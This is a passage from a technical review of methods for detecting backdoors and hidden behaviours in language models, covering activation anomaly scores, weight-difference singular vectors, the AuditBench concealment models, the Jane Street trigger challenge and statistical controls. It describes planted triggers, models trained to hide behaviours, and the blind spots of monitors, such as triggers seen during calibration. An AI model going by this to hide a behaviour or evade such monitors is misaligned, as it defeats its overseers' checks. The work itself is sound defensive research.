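| Science questions | 0.637 | 0.386* |

*The model did not clearly learn to behave differently for the two kinds of name.

A low score means little if the model never learned the faulty rule, since there was no anomalous behaviour to detect. Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded such cases, but reproducing their averages requires including at least some of them. Without the four marked results, the averages are 0.93 for Mistral and 0.90 for Llama. The two models still differ because the score was much less accurate for Llama than for Mistral on the population and sentiment tasks, which Llama did learn.

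High scores also need careful interpretation. The AUROC for modular addition was 1.000 in Mistral, although the model hadn't learned the faulty rule, so the detector must have picked up something else, perhaps a trace of the names. The score also worked when the correct answer and the faulty rule's answer were the same, with an AUROC of 0.926 for Mistral and 0.806 for Llama. It may be detecting that the model is in a different mode, which would be useful, or only that the prompt contains a different kind of name.

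For science questions, over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted set and over 99% were "false" in the test set. The population task had a similar reversal. Johnston and colleagues hadn't intended this, but they kept both tasks to see how the detectors would perform. The reversal may explain the poor result for Mistral on science questions, but the same model's score on populations was 1.000, so a large benign shift does not always make the method fail.

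The distance between the two kinds of prompt in activation space was a better predictor of success. Johnston and colleagues divided the squared distance between the two groups' means by the total variance of the activations. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1, though science questions were a notable exception. If the groups are equally large, a ratio of 0.1 means the difference between their means accounts for 2.5% of the total variance.

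An auditor can't compute this ratio in advance, because it requires knowing which prompts are anomalous. EleutherAI, the research group behind the study, looked for a substitute that needs no labels, but the variance of the models' outputs explained only about a fifth of the variation in the ratio. In the same progress report, the group called its results "discouraging" and said it was giving this line of work lower priority.

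Anomalous prompts were also common in these tests, whereas SPECTRE assumes that poisoned examples are rare. When half the prompts are anomalous, they add 25 times as much variance along the direction of their shift as when 1% are. The scores of 1.000 are therefore weak evidence that the method would find a rare trigger.

QUE scores prompts, so none of these figures measure how well it ranks components. EleutherAI's first progress report comes closer to testing this, with plots of Mistral's activations along the leading principal components. On the population task at layer 16, the first component separated anomalous prompts from normal ones. The second separated trusted prompts from normal test prompts, which probably reflects the difficulty of the questions. An auditor examining these two components would have found one real anomaly and one difference that was probably innocent. At layer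 1, the plots showed strong clusters that matched none of the known categories. On the sentiment task, the leading components at layer 16 did not separate normal from anomalous prompts.

The group also searched for the parts of the network that switch between the two behaviours by replacing activations from an Alice prompt with those from an otherwise identical Bob prompt. On several tasks, a connection between the last two MLP layers seemed to play a large role. The results of this search could serve as an independent check on a ranking of components, but the group did not use them this way, and the search needs known examples of the anomaly.

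### Measuring the angle from safe prompts

LatentBiopsy, the method in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026), finds the direction of greatest variance in the last-token residual stream activations of 200 safe prompts, without estimating a full covariance matrix. It fits a Gaussian to the angles between these activations and that direction, then gives a new prompt a high score if its angle is unusually large or small.

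He tested the method on six Qwen models of 0.5 to 0.8 billion parameters. They came from two families, each with a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a version whose ability to refuse requests had been removed. The AUROC ranged from 0.937 to 0.964 for telling harmful prompts from ordinary safe ones, and was 1.000 in every model for telling them from harmless prompts that sound aggressive. Removing the ability to refuse changed the AUROC for ordinary safe prompts by at most 0.005, which suggests that the models represent harmful prompts differently from ordinary safe ones whether or not they can refuse them.

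The trusted set can be small, which is an advantage. About 100 safe prompts were enough for an AUROC above 0.90 at nearly all layers. Using more than one direction made the results worse by 0.033 to 0.063.

The evidence that the method detects harmfulness is weaker. The harmful prompts all came from one collection, AdvBench, and their angles had a standard deviation of only 0.03 to 0.05 radians, compared with 0.18 to 0.27 for safe prompts. Llorente-Saguer suggests that a shared sentence template is the most likely reason. If so, the high AUROC may reflect the prompts' wording as much as their intent. He also chose the layer using the evaluation data, although this could not have mattered much because the AUROC varied by less than 0.08 across layers. He did not test prompts written to evade the detector.

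Harmful prompts had a wider angle than safe ones in the larger base model (1.81 radians against 1.16) but a narrower one in the smaller base model (1.36 against 1.82). Llorente-Saguer treats this as an unexplained difference between the families, but it may simply result from the arbitrary sign of a principal component. Reversing the sign changes the larger model's angles to 1.33 and 1.98, which are close to the smaller model's. The detector is unaffected because it treats deviations in both directions alike.

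LatentBiopsy uses the leading direction of normal data as a reference, not as a possible anomaly, whereas whitening would scale it down. A high AUROC here is not evidence that this direction is anomalous, and it doesn't identify the component that makes harmful prompts different.

### Many regions instead of one covariance

All these methods summarise normal behaviour by one mean and either one covariance matrix or one direction. This can fail if normal activations form separate clusters. Suppose that along some direction half the normal inputs lie around −5 and half around 5, with a standard deviation of 1 in each cluster, giving an overall variance of 26. A trigger that moves inputs to 0 puts them at the overall mean, where they look normal, although they are 5 standard deviations from the centre of either cluster. If 1% of inputs contain the trigger, the variance along this direction falls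 slightly, so a search for excess variance would rank that direction near the bottom.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) offer evidence in *From Directions to Regions* that language models organise activations into many local regions. They fitted a mixture of factor analysers, which describes the data as a collection of Gaussian regions. Region k has its own centre μₖ and covariance WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ, where the ten columns of Wₖ describe the main ways activations vary within the region, and Ψ is a noise covariance shared by all regions. They fitted mixtures with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions to 100 million activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

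Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", and others covered a broad topic such as films. Nearby regions often had related meanings. For 61% of the 670 regions examined, at least one of the region's three nearest neighbours shared its theme.

The regions scored between 60% and 86% on a test of how well a method isolates facts about a place, such as its continent or language, compared with 53% to 74% for principal components. But principal components did better in Llama on a test involving the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Both tests use labelled data to select the relevant parts, so they don't show that a search without labels would find an anomaly.

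An auditor could use such a model to score each input by its probability under the mixture, or to look for regions that new inputs enter much more often than trusted ones. The auditor would then inspect regions rather than single columns of Wₖ, which have no fixed meaning because rotating them leaves the region's covariance unchanged.

Fitting regions also takes far more data than estimating a single covariance. Shafran and colleagues had about 3,000 activations for each of their 32,000 regions, while a trusted set of 5,000 would leave most regions empty. One could fit the regions on ordinary text first and use the trusted set only for comparison, but a more flexible model of normal activations does not guarantee better detection. Johnston and colleagues transformed the activations of Llama 3.1 8B with a normalising flow, a neural network that learns to turn a complicated distribution into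 a simple one. The Mahalanobis distance scored an average of 0.737 on the transformed activations and 0.741 on the original ones.

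## Singular vectors of weights and weight changes

Training a backdoor into a model changes its weights, and this change is present even when the trigger never appears in the data and so has no effect on the activations. An auditor who has both a fine-tuned model and its base model can subtract one set of weights from the other and find the directions in which they differ most. The auditor can identify these candidate directions before the first triggered input arrives, then monitor the activations along them. Ziqian Zhong and Aditi Raghunathan developed this approach in *Watch the Weights*.

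### From a weight difference to a list of directions

Much of a transformer's work consists of multiplying an activation vector a by a weight matrix W. If fine-tuning changes the matrix by ΔW, the output for the same a changes by ΔW·a. Singular value decomposition writes the weight difference as

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

so the output changes by σ₁(v₁·a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·a)u₂ + …. Each right singular vector v determines which inputs are affected, the matching left singular vector u is the direction in which the output moves, and σ sets the size of the effect.

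Suppose ΔW has the rows (3, 0) and (4, 0). Its only nonzero singular value is 5, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (1, 0). For the activation (2, 7), fine-tuning shifts the output by 5 × 2 = 10 along u, a change of (6, 8). For (0, 7), the output doesn't change. If only the trigger makes the first coordinate nonzero, fine-tuning doesn't change the output on ordinary inputs, but the decomposition still gives u and v because it needs only ΔW.

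Zhong and Raghunathan decompose the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, one in attention and one in the MLP. They keep each matrix's 20 left singular vectors with the largest singular values, and leave out the last three layers for numerical stability. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, this gives 1,160 directions.

### The monitoring rule

The monitor computes the cosine between each token's residual stream vector and each direction, and records the lowest and highest values so far. It flags an input if any token's cosine with any direction falls outside this range by more than 0.01, then widens the range to include the new value. It keeps separate ranges for user tokens and model tokens.

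The rate of false alarms has a simple upper bound. Suppose n − 1 normal inputs have set the range for one direction, and another normal input arrives. Each of the n values is equally likely to be the highest, so the new one is the highest with probability 1/n, and the lowest with the same probability. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 2t/n. For 1,160 directions and 45,000 inputs, the bound is 5.2%, or twice that with separate ranges for user and model. Zhong and Raghunathan measured rates mostly below 1%, probably because an odd input breaks several ranges at once, while the formula counts each direction as a separate chance of a false alarm.

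The rule treats everything that has already happened as normal, so if the trigger occurs while the monitor is learning its ranges, the monitor may miss later uses of the trigger.

### Tests on backdoored models

The test models were versions of Llama 2 7B that comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. Some were fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small addition to each weight matrix, and some by updating all the weights. Others were trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with poisoned feedback. Zhong and Raghunathan set the ranges using real and synthetic chats, then tested prompts that contained the trigger.

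| Fine-tuning | Trigger | Flagged before the response | Flagged by the end of the response | False positives on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One rare word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any of three words | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
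| All weights | One rare word | 100% | 100% | below 0.60% |
| All weights | Two words together | 100% | 100% | below 0.60% |
| All weights | Either of two words | 93% | 93% | below 0.60% |
| Poisoned RLHF | A made-up string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

These are very good results, although the paper's claim to flag 93% to 100% of triggered responses leaves out the third row. Two of the three trigger words in that row were "2024" and "OpenAI", and Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the low rate to these words also occurring in ordinary chats. When they repeated the training with three rare words, the share of prompts flagged rose from 27% to 53%, but the share of responses flagged rose only from 67% to 70%. Common words therefore don't seem to explain the whole problem, though the new model was also somewhat incoherent.

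The three rows for models with all weights fine-tuned come from a second attempt. The first set of models produced incoherent text, and the monitor flagged only 56% of responses for two words together and 73% for either of two words. The paper's main table still contains these figures.

Zhong and Raghunathan also saved each retrained model at several points during training. The backdoors began to work properly at around step 250. The monitor flagged every triggered prompt from step 300 onwards, but for the first two kinds of trigger it already did so at step 100. The directions must therefore reflect a change in how the model processes the trigger words, which can come before the harmful behaviour.

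On the five RLHF models, Zhong and Raghunathan compared their monitor with two alternatives, allowing each at most 2% false positives. Their monitor caught 98.7% to 100% of triggered prompts. BEAT, which appends the suspect text to a harmful request and checks whether the model stops refusing, caught between 0% and 17%, though an appendix gives one figure of 32%. The comparison puts BEAT, which needs no access to the weights, at a disadvantage because the ordinary chats included instructions that can also stop a refusal, such as requests to summarise the passage above.

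The other alternative measured the length of the difference between the two models' activations on the same prompt. It caught 97% and 96% of triggered prompts in two models but between 12% and 52% in the other three. It also flagged 39% to 85% of harmful prompts that had no trigger. These models had learned to refuse harmful requests in the same round of training that planted the backdoor, so both kinds of prompt produced a large difference. Measuring separate directions can distinguish the two changes, which the total length combines into one number.

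In one of these models, principal component analysis of the activations separated triggered prompts from the rest when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but failed when it included 10. A single direction from the weight difference separated them cleanly. That direction was the twelfth strongest in its matrix, and an auditor without triggered prompts would not have known to choose it. This is a good reason to monitor many directions.

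### Tests on unlearning

Zhong and Raghunathan also tested models after unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. The monitor flagged 91% of responses to questions about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books. It flagged 95% of responses on harmful topics in a model whose training disrupts its internal representation of them, but only 36% in Zephyr-RMU, a model trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity. False positives on ordinary chats ranged from 0.7% to 1.8%.

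The test setup favored the monitor because Zhong and Raghunathan had first filtered the forgotten topics out of the chats used to set the ranges. In real use, people would ask about Harry Potter from the first day, and the ranges would widen to include their questions.

The same directions can be used to change a model's behaviour, by subtracting an activation's component along any direction that raises an alarm. In Zephyr-RMU, this restored 77% of the accuracy that unlearning had removed on biology questions, and 39% on cybersecurity questions. Zhong and Raghunathan had to tighten the ranges until the false positive rate reached 8.5% to get these results. At a rate of 0.9%, the subtraction restored only 26% of the lost accuracy in biology. It hardly changed the behaviour of the Harry Potter model, which afterwards connected the spider Aragog with Harry Potter but named R.L. Stine as the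 author. A direction can therefore help detect a change without giving much control over it.

### Why a change may concentrate in a few directions

LoRA concentrates the weight difference in a few singular vectors by design. The difference is a product BA in which B has only r columns, so at most r singular values are nonzero. If r is 8 in a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the top 20 singular vectors contain the entire change.

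When all the weights can change, the argument depends on what the model learns. One step of gradient descent on one token changes W by a multiple of gaᵀ, where a is the input to the layer and g is the gradient at its output. This matrix has a single nonzero singular value. If the layer trains on the same input T times, the changes add up to a multiple of (g₁ + … + g_T)aᵀ, which still has only one nonzero singular value. Training on a trigger comes close to this case because the same words appear in hundreds of examples, each requiring the same change.

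Suppose 300 steps each make a change of size 1. If they all share the same g and a, the total change has one nonzero singular value, 300. If their g vectors are all orthogonal to one another, and so are their a vectors, it has 300 singular values of 1. Real training falls in between. The inputs to a layer shift as earlier layers learn, and common optimisers rescale each weight separately, which can spread the change across still more directions.

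Fine-tuning that teaches a model many things at once produces many directions of similar strength, so a small planted change may fall outside the top 20. The fully fine-tuned models did not test this, because half of their 1,252 training examples contained the trigger. The RLHF models were a harder test because Zhong and Raghunathan compared them with a base model that had no safety training, so the weight difference also included the changes from that training.

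### A large change is a trained change

A singular value of the weight difference measures how strongly training changed a matrix along one direction, but not whether the change was wanted. To audit three public chat models, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and collected those that produced the highest and lowest cosine similarities with each direction. Many contained refusals or attempts to get around the models' safety training, but others concerned marketing, mathematics or prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

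The word "Midjourney" appeared in 1.6% of the extreme conversations for OLMo, 1.0% for Qwen and 0.5% for Llama. All three models processed the same conversations, so the difference must come from the models. Zhong and Raghunathan traced the topic to a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations in OLMo's fine-tuning data, which is public. Their method detected the topic even though the word occurs in only about 0.1% of the fine-tuning examples.

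The evidence for other findings is weaker. Zhong and Raghunathan conclude that Qwen's training included material on Chinese ideology, but the Chinese word for "socialism" appeared in 15 of its extreme conversations, compared with 11 for OLMo and 10 for Llama. The word "marketing" was less common in OLMo's extreme conversations (1.6%) than in its fine-tuning data (2.8%). The directions were also hard to interpret. A language model wrote a short label for each end of each direction, and many labels describe only punctuation or where the text breaks off.

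None of these topics is a fault. A backdoor, if it appeared at all, would be in the same list as refusals, marketing and image prompts, and an auditor could not distinguish it by its singular value. The audit can also reveal only behaviours that occur in the conversations. The weights can provide a direction for a backdoor that nobody has triggered, but the monitor can raise an alarm only once someone triggers it.

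The choice of base model determines what counts as a change. Comparing a model with its immediate predecessor isolates the last round of training, but someone who downloads a model may not know what that predecessor was. Subtraction also removes everything the two models share, including any backdoor already in the base model. An attacker could reorder the coordinates of the residual stream, which leaves the model's outputs unchanged but makes the subtraction meaningless. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that the unusually large weight difference would reveal the reordering.

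### Keeping only the strongest direction

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) introduces SVD rank truncation, which tries to isolate a hidden behaviour by replacing each weight difference with its leading term, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, and adding that term to the base weights. The resulting model should reveal the behaviour more readily if the leading term holds the behaviour and the weaker terms hold any training to conceal it. The mathematics does not guarantee that training will separate the two in this way.

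The test used AuditBench, a set of 56 language models with 14 different hidden behaviours, which the models were trained not to admit to. Truncation did substantially better than earlier methods on models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, but little better than the baseline on models that had learned it from example conversations. This may be because documents can describe a behaviour, so the model can report it once the concealment is gone. A model that has only seen examples may follow the pattern without being able to describe it.

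A second method in the same work, adversarial decoding, compares the scores that the fine-tuned model and a reference model give to each possible next token, then amplifies the differences. This brings out tokens that fine-tuning had made too unlikely to appear. The method matched the performance of truncation without using the weights, and it worked without the base model when the reference was a model with a safety prompt. The results therefore support comparing a model with a reference, but they don't show that the leading singular vector is the best way to do it.

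### The Jane Street warm-up model

Jane Street, a trading firm, held a public challenge to find the triggers in a set of backdoored language models. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes one entrant's attempt. The small warm-up model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with changes to its MLP matrices, and one singular value dominated the weight difference.

Other participants suggested exaggerating the change, so the entrant set the weights to W_base + αΔW. At an α of about 5, the model consistently recited the digits of the golden ratio in words. Lower values worked less reliably, and 10 produced gibberish. Because one singular value dominated, scaling ΔW was close to amplifying a single direction. The output suggested a mathematical trigger, and questions about the digits of π soon produced the same recitation.

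The organisers later revealed that the trigger was π to a certain number of decimal places. But the backdoor also responded to some questions about other constants, and even to "What are the first 31415 digits banana". Because so many prompts produced the same output, the entrant doubted for some time that π was the real trigger.

The singular vectors were little help with the warm-up model. The entrant compared them with the vocabulary's token vectors, and most of the closest tokens looked like junk. The same technique worked on one of the three large models, whose changes were in the attention matrices and less concentrated. Tokens containing "O" and ".O" stood out in its early layers, which led to the discovery that the model simulated Conway's Game of Life when given a grid of these characters. The technique did not solve the other two large models. In this account, a dominant singular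 value made it easy to detect a narrow change, but finding out what the change did took other methods and some guessing.

### Decomposing one model's weights

Without a base model, an auditor can decompose the fine-tuned weights directly, but the top singular vectors may then reflect what the model learned in pretraining rather than in fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan tried this on the five RLHF models. At a false-positive rate of about 10%, the monitor flagged every triggered response in two models, 45% and 43% in another two, and 7% in the last, which is no better than flagging inputs at random. They suspect that the main cause is noise left over from the random initial weights.

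*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) decomposed the output matrix, which turns the final residual stream vector into a score for every token. Each left singular vector has one entry per token, so the tokens with the highest entries suggest what the vector represents. In GPT-OSS-120B, the top tokens for one vector were words from software engineering, such as "Arguments" and "Dependencies". In Gemma-2-2B, the top tokens for the leading vector were old English spellings with the long s (ſ), and in Qwen2.5-1.5B, those for several vectors were Korean characters.

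Miyashita takes the old spellings as a sign that Gemma's training data included many historical documents. The top tokens for that direction have an average cosine similarity of 0.88. But he reports that tokens absent from the training data also end up with nearly identical vectors, so the similarity might mean that the model rarely saw these spellings. He does not subtract the average token vector first, which may explain why Gemma's leading singular value is 410 and the next only 107. He also examines only one end of each direction, although the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary.

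Miyashita reports that some directions in Qwen contain ethically inappropriate words, both before and after instruction training. He does not print the words, so anyone checking the claim must repeat the analysis and guess which ones he means. Their presence would be weak evidence about the model's behaviour, since a model may need to represent a word to refuse or discuss it.

Miyashita also proposes a score for finding glitch tokens, which cause erratic output, usually because they were rare in training. The score multiplies each of a token's entries in the left singular vectors by the corresponding singular value, then adds up the absolute values of the products. These products are the coordinates of the token's vector along the right singular vectors, so a low score mostly means that the vector is short. In GPT-OSS-120B, 9,819 tokens fell below the threshold, including one well-known glitch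 token. One known case can't establish how accurate the score is, and Miyashita leaves a comparison with labelled glitch tokens to future work.

Attention heads provide stronger evidence that singular vectors can match a model's features. Each head in an attention layer selects which earlier tokens to draw on by scoring pairs of tokens. For tokens with residual stream vectors r and s, the score is rᵀΩs, where Ω is a matrix of learned weights. The decomposition of Ω splits this score into terms σ(r·u)(v·s), so a term is large only if r has a large component along u and s has one along v.

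Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, trained a small artificial model whose features they could observe directly. The model had 20 features in 10 dimensions, and its one attention head had to respond when one particular feature was in the first token and another was in the second. After training, Ω had one large singular value, and its singular vectors matched the two features. In a larger version with 20 pairs of features, the singular vectors matched every pair.

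They also prove that, for a single pair, each singular vector points along Σ⁻¹x, where x is the feature and Σ describes how all the features are spread across the space. If the spread is even, the singular vector and the feature point the same way. Otherwise the singular vector still detects the feature but may point in a somewhat different direction, like the two vectors that whitening produces for a trigger. When Franco and colleagues spread the artificial features about as unevenly as those they estimated for GPT-2, the average cosine between singular vectors and features was still above 0.75 (an angle of about 41 degrees).

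Because the true features of real language models are unknown, Franco and colleagues tested whether a few terms account for most of a head's preference for one token over the others, as they should if singular vectors match features. They examined heads that earlier research had linked to the simple task of completing a sentence with the right one of two names. In Pythia-160M, one to four terms were typically enough to reach the full preference. That count can understate the number of terms involved, because negative terms may cancel some of the positive ones. But the pattern also appeared in a separate measure of sparsity, and it disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors without changing the singular values. This is good indirect evidence that singular vectors match features, although some heads showed the pattern only weakly.

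The largest terms often corresponded to the smallest singular values. An auditor who inspected only the few directions with the largest singular values in these heads would have missed some of the ones that mattered most for the task.

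## Checking whether a flagged component matters

A component can rank near the top of an anomaly ranking even if nothing is wrong with the network. Suppose an auditor ranks the 458,752 MLP neurons of the language model Llama 3.1 8B by standardised entropy, measured against each layer's mean as in entropy pruning. One neuron lies 4 standard deviations below its layer's mean and ranks 200th. The auditor needs to know whether chance could explain this score, what the neuron responds to, and whether it affects the model's output.

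### Flags that chance would produce

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) attributes the result to testing many places without correcting for the number of tests.

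There are far more chances to make this mistake in a language model. If values were normally distributed, 0.135% of them would fall more than 3 standard deviations below the mean, so a cut at that point would flag about 619 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B even if nothing were wrong with them. About 14.5 would fall more than 4 standard deviations below the mean, as the auditor's neuron does.

An auditor who uses a fixed cutoff assumes that ordinary scores are normally distributed and that their spread can be estimated. Unusual neurons can distort that estimate. Suppose the ordinary neurons in a layer have a standard deviation of 0.02 nats, and 1% of the layer's neurons are specialists with entropies 0.40 nats lower. The specialists raise the overall standard deviation to 0.045 nats. A neuron with a shortfall of 0.10 nats then lies only 2.2 standard deviations below the mean instead of 5.

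The median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance from the median, resists this distortion as long as most neurons are ordinary. For normally distributed data, multiplying the MAD by 1.48 gives the standard deviation. Measured this way, the same neuron lies 4.9 units below the median.

False-discovery control instead limits the expected share of false flags among all flags. For each score, the usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, divides the number of scores expected by chance to be at least as extreme by the score's rank. For the neuron in 200th place, the ratio is 14.5/200, or 7%, so it passes at a 10% limit. *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (Efron, 2008) gives a similar example from a prostate cancer study. Seventeen genes had scores in a range where 2.68 were expected by chance, so about one in six was probably a false discovery.

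All three rules depend on the shape of the distribution of ordinary scores. The table shows how many neurons each rule would flag in Llama 3.1 8B if every neuron were ordinary, first with normally distributed scores and then with scores from a Laplace distribution, which has longer tails.

| Rule | Normal scores | Laplace scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations below the mean | 619 | 3,300 |
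| 3 scaled MADs below the median | 619 | 10,500 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 10%, assuming normal scores | usually none | 2,100 |

The MAD rule does worst on Laplace scores because it measures the middle of the distribution and does not account for the tails. Benjamini–Hochberg's nominal limit would be 10% false flags, but all 2,100 flags were false. *False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution* (2019) warns of this problem, which arises whenever the assumed distribution of ordinary scores (the null distribution) is wrong.

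Efron addresses this by estimating the null distribution from the scores themselves, assuming that at least 90% of cases are ordinary. *Empirical null and false discovery rate inference for exponential families* (2008) extends the method to non-normal distributions. But the estimate has to be accurate. If the true standard deviation were 10% larger than the auditor thought, the expected number of neurons scoring below the flagged one by chance would be about 64 instead of 14.5, and the estimated share of false flags would rise from 7% to 32%.

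Benjamini and Hochberg's original guarantee also assumes independent scores, but many neurons respond to the same tokens. A stricter version, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, allows any dependence. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) uses it to test 6,320 possible connections among 80 biological neurons, where a plain 5% cut would produce about 316 false discoveries. With *m* tests, the procedure divides the limit by roughly ln *m* + 0.58, which is 13.6 for Llama's neurons, so the flagged neuron would no longer pass.

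Passing shows only that a neuron differs from most of the others, so a neuron that specialises in French would count as a true discovery.

### Controls

Controls repeat the analysis in a setting that lacks one possible cause of the result.

| Control | What the auditor does | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled columns | Shuffles each neuron's values across inputs, separately for each neuron | A direction that stands out only because of single neurons |
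| Random directions | Scores directions chosen at random | A score that most directions would get |
| Second dataset | Repeats the scoring on other text | A quirk of the first dataset |
| Second training seed | Trains the network again from other random weights and looks for a matching component | An accident of one training run |
| Randomly initialised network | Repeats the analysis on an untrained copy | A result that needs no learning |

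Shuffling is useless for the auditor's neuron because it only reorders the neuron's values, which leaves their entropy the same. It is more useful for directions. In the earlier example of a trigger that shifts 100 neurons slightly, shuffling stops the shifts from occurring on the same inputs, so the combined direction looks almost Gaussian. A massive activation would still stand out after shuffling because its variance comes from a single column.

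Random directions can be too weak a baseline for a flagged direction. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) draws them either uniformly or from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations. The Gaussian is usually a harder test for a ranking by variance, since it favours directions in which activations vary a lot. Neither method accounts for the flagged direction having been selected from many candidates. A fairer comparison is with the top-ranked direction from the same search on shuffled data.

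A component can fail to reappear on a second dataset and still be real. Efron estimated that about 422 of the 6,033 genes in the cancer study were truly different, but only 51 had strong enough evidence to report. He expected a rerun to give a list of similar length that barely overlapped with the first. A backdoor neuron would also fail to reappear if the second dataset didn't contain its trigger.

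Neurons have no fixed identity across training runs, so comparing a model with one trained from a second seed requires matching their neurons by activations on the same inputs. A component with a match may still be harmful, because poisoned data could plant the same backdoor in both runs. Someone who receives a finished model can seldom retrain it to make this comparison.

A randomly initialised network is easier to obtain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes analysing B untrained copies and computing

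p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained model) / (B + 1).

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%. That is too high for testing hundreds of thousands of neurons one by one. The auditor can instead compare the most extreme score in each network, which takes a single test and accounts for having searched many neurons.

The paper applied its test to classifiers that predict the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations. These classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on the activations of 100 randomly re-initialised copies of BERT. When the task was to predict parts of speech, BERT's classifiers beat those from the re-initialised copies only at the middle layers. The words already contained much of the information, and the random layers passed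 it on.

If labels are available, an auditor can also build a control for each component separately. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) made synthetic "knockoffs" of 512 sparse autoencoder components in the small model Pythia-70M. The knockoffs imitate the components' correlations with one another but carry no extra information about the label, here a film review's sentiment. A component passes if it is sufficiently more useful than its knockoff for predicting the label. With the false-discovery rate limited to 10%, 129 of the 512 components passed.

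Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, which goes too far because a component irrelevant to sentiment may represent something else. He also tested only the 512 most active of 32,768 components, which would probably exclude a component that responds to a rare trigger.

### Readable directions in untrained networks

Directions in untrained networks can be just as easy to label as those in trained ones, so a clear label does not by itself show that a flagged direction is meaningful. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained autoencoders on copies of the models with random weights, and on a control in which every token received fresh random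 noise as its input vector.

A language model then wrote an explanation for each of 100 components per autoencoder, based on the texts that activated the component most. An explanation's score measured how well the language model could use it to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activated the component. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the noise control were close to chance. Common measures of how well an autoencoder reconstructs the activations were also often similar for trained and random networks.

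One component from an untrained network responded to the word "trainers" regardless of its meaning. Its top texts were about tennis coaches, medical training equipment and running shoes. Such components can arise without training, because even a random network gives each token the same vector every time it occurs. Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers preserve or even amplify this structure, but they don't settle which explanation matters more.

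The entropy of a component's activation across tokens is low if only a few tokens activate it. This entropy rose in later layers of trained networks but stayed low in random networks. High entropy alone is not a sign of learning, since the noise control also scored high. But the trained network had components with both high entropy and good explanations, which suggests that they respond to a meaning shared by different words.

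The overlap is not universal. Heap and colleagues found a wider gap in small models, and they cite earlier work in which explanation scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers. They also do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained networks.

The result means that a readable label is weak evidence that training produced a direction, and no evidence that the direction is harmful. It is also unclear how many of the ICA components that responded to particular words depend on training, because Liu and Han did not fit ICA to an untrained copy of the model.

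Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model but made part of the autoencoder random. These autoencoders scored about as well as ordinary ones on explanations (0.87 against 0.90), on classifying text with a few components (0.69 against 0.72) and on targeted edits to the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). The similar scores are weaker evidence against ordinary autoencoders than they appear, because the rest of each partly random autoencoder could still learn. In one version, the directions could rotate up to 37 degrees from their random starting points.

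Their test on artificial data is more worrying for anyone looking for rare triggers. They created 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, some much more frequent than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them frequent, although the reconstructions explained 71% of the variance.

### Reading the top inputs

To inspect the flagged neuron, the auditor runs the model on a large body of text, records the neuron's value at every token, and reads the passages with the highest and lowest values. Suppose the top 20 passages all mention the year 2024. The auditor can then write new sentences, some with 2024 and others with different years or numbers, and check whether the neuron responds only to the ones with 2024.

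The 20 tokens out of a million that activate a neuron most strongly are 0.002% of the data, so they may not represent what the neuron usually does. A polysemantic neuron may respond to something else in another dataset. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites research on BERT in which single neurons only appeared to encode a concept. Reading passages from the middle of the neuron's activation range and from a second dataset helps catch such misreadings.

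Even a correct description of what a neuron responds to may not show what the neuron does. A neuron that responds to 2024 could help the model reason about dates, or it could be part of a backdoor like the one triggered by "Current year: 2024" in the tests of weight monitoring. To tell these apart, the auditor has to change the neuron and see how the output changes.

### Ablation

Ablation replaces a neuron's value with one that carries no information about the input. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared four replacements: zero, the neuron's mean, its most common value (which they call the peak), and a value taken from a random input. They point out that ablation removes information and may also produce activations that the later layers have never received, either of which can harm the model.

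The replacement value used in an ablation can have a large effect on the result. Mistral 7B normally predicted the next token correctly 60% of the time. After Pochinkov and colleagues ablated a random half of its attention neurons, accuracy was 51% with peak values, 50% with means and 48% with zeros, but only 18% to 27% with values from random inputs. In an image model, the first three methods gave similar results. These figures come from ablating many neurons at once, so they are weak evidence about the effect of a single MLP neuron.

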